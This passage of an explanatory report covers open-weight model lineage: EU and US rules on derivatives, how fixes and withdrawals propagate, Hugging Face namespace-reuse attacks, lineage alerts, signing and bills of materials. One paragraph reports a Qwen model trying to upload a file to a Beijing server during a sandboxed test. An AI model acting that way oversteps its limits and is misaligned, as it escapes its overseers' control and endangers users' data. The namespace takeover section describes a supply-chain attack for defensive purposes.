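The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that everything this provider does to a model after the main pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. A derivation graph shows Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version as parent and child, but under this rule they are one model, provided by Alibaba.

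A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, so the documentation can cover just the last round of training. If the base model's developer never published proper documentation, users of the new model won't get it from the modifier either. The Act's rules for high-risk uses are separate, so a company that puts a lightly fine-tuned model into a high-risk product can still have duties for that product.

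### American laws that depend on a model's ancestry

The EU rule depends mainly on how much training a modifier adds, whereas recent American proposals depend on who made the original model, so even a quantized copy can fall under them.

The US *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced in AGORA, already requires the Department of Defense to remove AI developed by DeepSeek, by the Chinese investment firm High Flyer or by companies linked to High Flyer. Contractors can't use it in their work for the department, though the Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes such as research and security testing.

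The department must also consider guidance against AI from a wider group of companies, including any based in a "covered nation". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among these nations. Freshfields advises that contractors will have to investigate where the AI they use comes from and who owns it.

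The mandatory ban covers DeepSeek's AI and any "successor", but its definition does not mention derivatives. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is covered because DeepSeek developed it, even though its weights descend from Alibaba's. OpenR1-Distill-7B, the open attempt to replicate it, probably isn't covered. An American company's fine-tune of DeepSeek-V3 is harder to classify, because DeepSeek developed most of what is in it but not the finished model.

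The Senate's defence bill for 2027 is meant to close this gap. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that section 1651 would require the department to prohibit models from ten companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, as well as "derivative models". A model would count as derivative if its weights, parameters or training outputs came substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. OpenR1-Distill-7B would probably qualify on two grounds, because it was built on Qwen's weights and trained on R1's answers.

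It is unclear whether "substantially" covers Composer 2, because its weights all descend from a Chinese base but Cursor did most of the training. It is even less clear whether the word covers a merge that is one-tenth Qwen. The bill's reference to distillation would also be hard to enforce, as the dispute over Kimi K3 suggests.

None of this was law in mid-October. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its version of the 2027 bill by then, but the Senate version had passed only in committee.

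A separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would cover the whole federal government. Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced it in the House on 1 October 2026. As Zhou describes it, agencies could not use restricted models or buy software that relies on them. A vendor that built a product on Qwen could therefore lose its federal customers even if it ran the model entirely on American servers.

### Disclosing a model's ancestry

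Private companies remain free to use Chinese models, but this use may not be apparent. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Payment records also do little to show who uses these models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that both companies told investigators they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

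The Trump administration has considered requiring US companies that use Chinese AI to disclose it on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. It was unclear in November whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

Any such rule would have to specify how many generations back a company must look. Airbnb knows that it uses Qwen because it customised the models itself. A company that buys an American product built on a fine-tune of Qwen may know only the seller's name for the model. It could disclose the Chinese base model only if every developer in between had passed on that information.

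## What happens downstream when a base model is flawed, withdrawn or closed?

A fine-tuned model usually keeps working if its base model disappears, because it contains its own copy of the weights. For the same reason, repairs to the base model don't carry over to it. Someone has to remake the fine-tuned model or repair it separately, and its owner may never learn that this is necessary.

### Frozen copies and repairs

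Updating a base model doesn't change the models already fine-tuned from it. A fine-tune is somewhat like a program with its own pasted-in copy of a software library, which is ready-made code that many programs use. Programs that instead load the library from a shared location all get a fix as soon as someone updates that one copy.

Suppose a base model has weights θ, and its maker repairs a flaw by publishing new weights θ + ρ. An existing fine-tune still has weights θ + Δ. The most reliable remedy is to repeat the fine-tuning from the repaired base, but this requires the original training data and settings. A cheaper option is to add the repair to the fine-tune directly:

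θ_patched = θ + Δ + ρ

If the base is (1, 2), the fine-tune is (2, 2) and the repaired base is (1, 1), then ρ is (0, −1), and adding it to the fine-tune gives a patched fine-tune of (2, 1). A task-vector merge uses the same arithmetic and carries the same risk that the two changes interfere with each other. The patch works only if the maker repaired the existing weights. If the new version comes from a fresh pre-training run, its neurons are in a different order, so there is no usable ρ.

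Quantized copies are easy to remake, because anyone can rerun the rounding on the repaired weights. A merge is harder to remake, because its maker can rerun the recipe only after someone has repaired each parent that has the flaw.

Adapters, which make up 41% of the derived models in Wei and colleagues' graph, are the exception because they need the base model at run time. If the base's owner replaces its files with repaired ones under the same name, users who load the latest version get the repair without any change to the adapter. The adapter may then work less well, because its maker trained it on the old weights. If the base disappears, the adapter is useless to anyone who hasn't kept a copy of the base.

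In October 2026, the AI company Cohere said that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). If Alibaba corrected this behaviour in a new release, copies that people had already downloaded would not change. Owners of fine-tuned versions would have to test whether their models do the same thing.

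Stan also reports that Alibaba added safety training to its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, and removed training data meant to make it better at cyberattacks. But Alibaba has not published Qwen4-Max's weights, so nobody outside the company can build models that inherit these improvements.

### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York company, removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024. It had been downloaded over 6 million times in the previous month, more than any other image generator on the Hub, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Stanford researchers had found links to child abuse images in the dataset used to train the model, and IEEE Spectrum had been asking why the model was still available. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down. ABC News' *Child abuse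 images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained.

The removal broke some software even for people who had a complete fine-tune. Many fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion circulate as a single file that holds the weights but not all the settings needed to run them. Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image generators, looked up the missing settings in Runway's repository. In a post to affected users, Nair explained that loading would still work for anyone with a saved copy of the repository, and that everyone else could direct the software to another Stable Diffusion 1.5 repository. Nair's example used the repository of DreamShaper, which is itself a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

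Replacements appeared quickly. A community account for "legacy deprecated" models has a copy last updated on 7 September 2024, nine days after the removal, according to the account's page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*. The copy's download counter later showed 3.77 million. Other users made their own mirrors, including one that is not affiliated with Runway, according to its card, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*.

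The withdrawal therefore inconvenienced most users only briefly, but it did more lasting damage to the derivation graph. Older model cards name a parent that no longer exists, while newer ones may name a mirror, so models made from the same weights can appear to have different parents.

The removal achieved little as a safety measure, because Civitai, another hub for image models, still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives, IEEE Spectrum found. David Thiel, the Stanford researcher who led the work on the dataset, wanted hubs to withdraw all the "tainted models", according to ABC News. They would first need to know which models descend from the original, and a derivation graph could at least give them a list to check.

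Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2 models later disappeared from the Hub as well, and users again looked for unofficial copies.

### Abandoned names

On Hugging Face, a deleted account can be more dangerous than a deleted model because anyone can register the account's name again. Model identifiers start with that name, and *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that a stranger could publish a different model under the old identifier. Software that requests the model by name would then download the replacement.

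If the original owner deleted the model along with the account, programs that use it fail first, which at least warns their developers. Developers get no such warning if the owner transferred the model to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. The programs keep working, so nobody has a reason to update them. The redirect ends when someone else registers the old name and recreates the model there.

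Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that cloud services from Google and Microsoft still offered models whose owners had deleted their accounts. On each service, the researchers took over one abandoned name, and their replacement model gave them access to the environment running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

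Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans every day for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. This protects Google's customers but not other people who download models by name. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the wider risk remained.

If someone takes over a base model's name and uploads a different model under it, the next user to load an adapter built on the original may download the impostor as its base. A full fine-tune made before the takeover is safe because its weights are already fixed. The graph would also become wrong without anyone editing it. Uploaders identify parents by name, so every model that listed the original as its parent would appear to descend from the replacement.

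Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to request a specific revision of a model instead of the latest one, and to keep their own checked copy for sensitive uses. This is good advice, but staying on one revision also blocks later repairs. A team that does this with an adapter's base model has to look for new versions itself and decide when to adopt them.

### When a developer stops publishing weights

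If a company stops publishing weights, users keep the models they already downloaded but lose the improved versions and fixes they might have expected. In April 2026, for example, Meta launched Muse Spark, which its *Introducing Muse Spark* presents as the first of a new family, but kept the weights private. In August, it published the smaller Muse Glimmer, its first open model in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more would follow.

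In October, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token.

These releases only partly fill the gap. Someone with a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B can now choose between two successors: Muse Glimmer, which is almost four times as large, and Muse Spark Open, which is about a hundred times as large. A compressed Muse Glimmer fits on a single consumer graphics card, but Muse Spark Open needs two high-end Apple desktops with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. A Llama adapter won't work with either model, because an adapter's matrices have to match the base model's layers. Meta also released the larger model under a new licence with "limited commercial terms", which it says let many developers use the model for free.

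Alibaba has moved in the other direction. On 3 August 2026, it announced Qwen3.8-Max and said it would publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Four days later, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to take a share of large companies' revenue from the next open-weight Qwen, even if they ran it on their own servers. The timing suggests that the next model was Qwen3.8-Max. In November, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max with closed weights.

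Alibaba has not yet retreated from open weights as far as Meta has. It also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, but it continued to publish smaller models, and Qwen's share of derivatives grew. Few developers could fine-tune Qwen4-Max even if its weights were open, since its 2.4 trillion weights would take up 1.2 terabytes at 4 bits each. Alibaba says that smaller Qwen4 models will arrive soon, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026). Whether those models have open weights matters much more to people who build on Qwen.

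If a developer abandons a model family, outsiders can keep fine-tuning it but usually can't rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the recipe for its training data. If a flaw comes from pre-training data, the original developer may therefore be the only one who can fix it at its source. There are exceptions outside that group, such as a Swiss public consortium that, according to Mozilla, released its model's data and training code along with the weights.

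### The cost of switching to another base

The computing power needed to move a small fine-tune to a new base is cheap. Training a model with 8 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the approximation used earlier for the EU threshold. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 33 hours and cost about $67 to rent at $2 an hour.

Most of the expense of replacing a base model comes from testing the new model's accuracy and safety, checking its licence, and adjusting any prompts and software written for the old one. The developer also needs the original training data. Someone who built on another person's fine-tune may not have all of it, because the earlier developer may have kept that data private.

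Developers' preferred base for new language-model derivatives changed from Mistral to Meta and then to Qwen within about two years. That is good evidence that people starting new projects can switch easily, but weaker evidence about people with finished products, who may have kept their existing base model. Meta's models had 227 million downloads in 2026, according to Hugging Face's August report, quoted in Fortune (2026), even though Meta had published no new open model for over a year. Automated systems account for some of those downloads. Lambert and Brand also see signs in their data that American models stay relatively popular long after release.

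If Alibaba stopped publishing small models, new projects would probably move to another family fairly soon, provided a competitive one was available. Both earlier changes happened because developers found a base they preferred, so neither is evidence of how developers would cope without a good alternative. Existing Qwen derivatives would stay in use for much longer, but their developers would have no further repairs from Alibaba to build on.

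### Sending a warning along the graph

GitHub automatically warns developers when a package their program depends on has a known security flaw. A model hub could do something similar with its derivation graph. Rahman and colleagues describe the necessary search, which starts at the flawed model and finds its recorded children, then their children, and so on until none are left. The hub could then notify the owner of every model found.

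Hugging Face does not appear to alert the owners of derivative models when a base model is flawed, withdrawn or closed. The closest feature in its documentation is the `new_version` link on a model's page. Someone outside the company could build an alert, since automated accounts such as Librarian Bot already contact owners about missing metadata.

An alert can reach a model only if every link on the way to it is on record. If the probability that a link is recorded is p, and links go missing independently, the probability of reaching a model n generations down is

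pⁿ

The table shows this for two values of p. The first is an optimistic assumption. The second is the share of models in the most downloaded fifth that had lineage metadata when Lan and colleagues checked. This share probably underestimates p, because some of those models have no parent to record.

| Generations below the flawed model | 80% of links recorded | 46% of links recorded |
|---|---|---|
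| 1 | 80% | 46% |
| 2 | 64% | 21% |
| 3 | 51% | 10% |

Even with 80% of links recorded, an alert would miss about half of the third generation. Overall coverage would be better because most families are shallow. In Laufer and colleagues' data, about 150,000 fine-tunes are one recorded step from the top of their family, 30,000 are two steps away and 11,000 are three or more. Alerts sent from the top would reach about 76% of these fine-tunes. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because missing links make families look shallower than they are.

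Merges are easier to reach if both parents descend from the flawed model. Suppose each parent is a child of that model, so there are two separate routes of two links each. Each route is complete with probability 0.64, and the probability that at least one is complete is

1 − (1 − 0.64)² = 0.87

In practice, links don't go missing independently. Because Unsloth's 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B named no parent, a warning about Meta's model would not have reached any of the copy's more than 2,000 children. Filling in the missing parents of widely used copies would therefore improve alerts far more than filling in the same number of fields at random.

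Alerting a derivative's owner is also not enough on its own. The owner may have abandoned the model, and people who have already downloaded it won't necessarily see a notice on its page. Private fine-tunes aren't in the graph. A derivative may not have inherited the flaw, so a useful alert would include a test for it that the derivative's owner can run.

### Model signing and bills of materials

Model signing lets users check that a model's files are the ones its publisher released. The publisher calculates a hash of each file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone can verify the signature without knowing that key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a standard tool for this in April 2025. Nvidia began signing the models it publishes in its catalogue the same year.

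Signatures would help with both mirrors and abandoned account names. If Runway had signed Stable Diffusion 1.5, users could have checked that a volunteer's copy was identical to the original. Someone who took over an abandoned name could not produce the previous owner's signature, although this protects only users whose software checks signatures.

A signature does not show which base a model was derived from. Two fine-tunes of one base can have nearly identical weights, but their hashes are as different as those of unrelated files. A signature also does not show that a model is safe, because a publisher can validly sign a model that contains a backdoor.

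The two main formats for software bills of materials, or component lists, are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023 and SPDX in 2024. Both can record a model's supplier, version, licence, file hashes and training data, as well as the models it descends from. Identifying a parent by its hash would improve on the `base_model` field, because the link would still work if the parent's owner renamed the model, and it would show exactly which version the developer started from.

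Legal requirements for such lists are still limited. The EU's AI Act requires model providers to keep documentation but doesn't prescribe either format. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require makers of software and connected devices to draw up a software bill of materials. But that list only has to cover top-level dependencies, so a company whose product uses a third-generation fine-tune might list that model and none of its ancestors.

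Like a model card, a bill of materials also depends on its author's honesty and knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that their base was a re-uploaded copy of Llama will leave Llama out, and someone who wants to hide it can do the same. Hubs could catch many of these omissions by comparing weights at upload. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads at most about 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-weight model. The Hub gains roughly 2,500 models a day, so checking them all would mean reading about 750 gigabytes a day, even if every model had seven billion weights.
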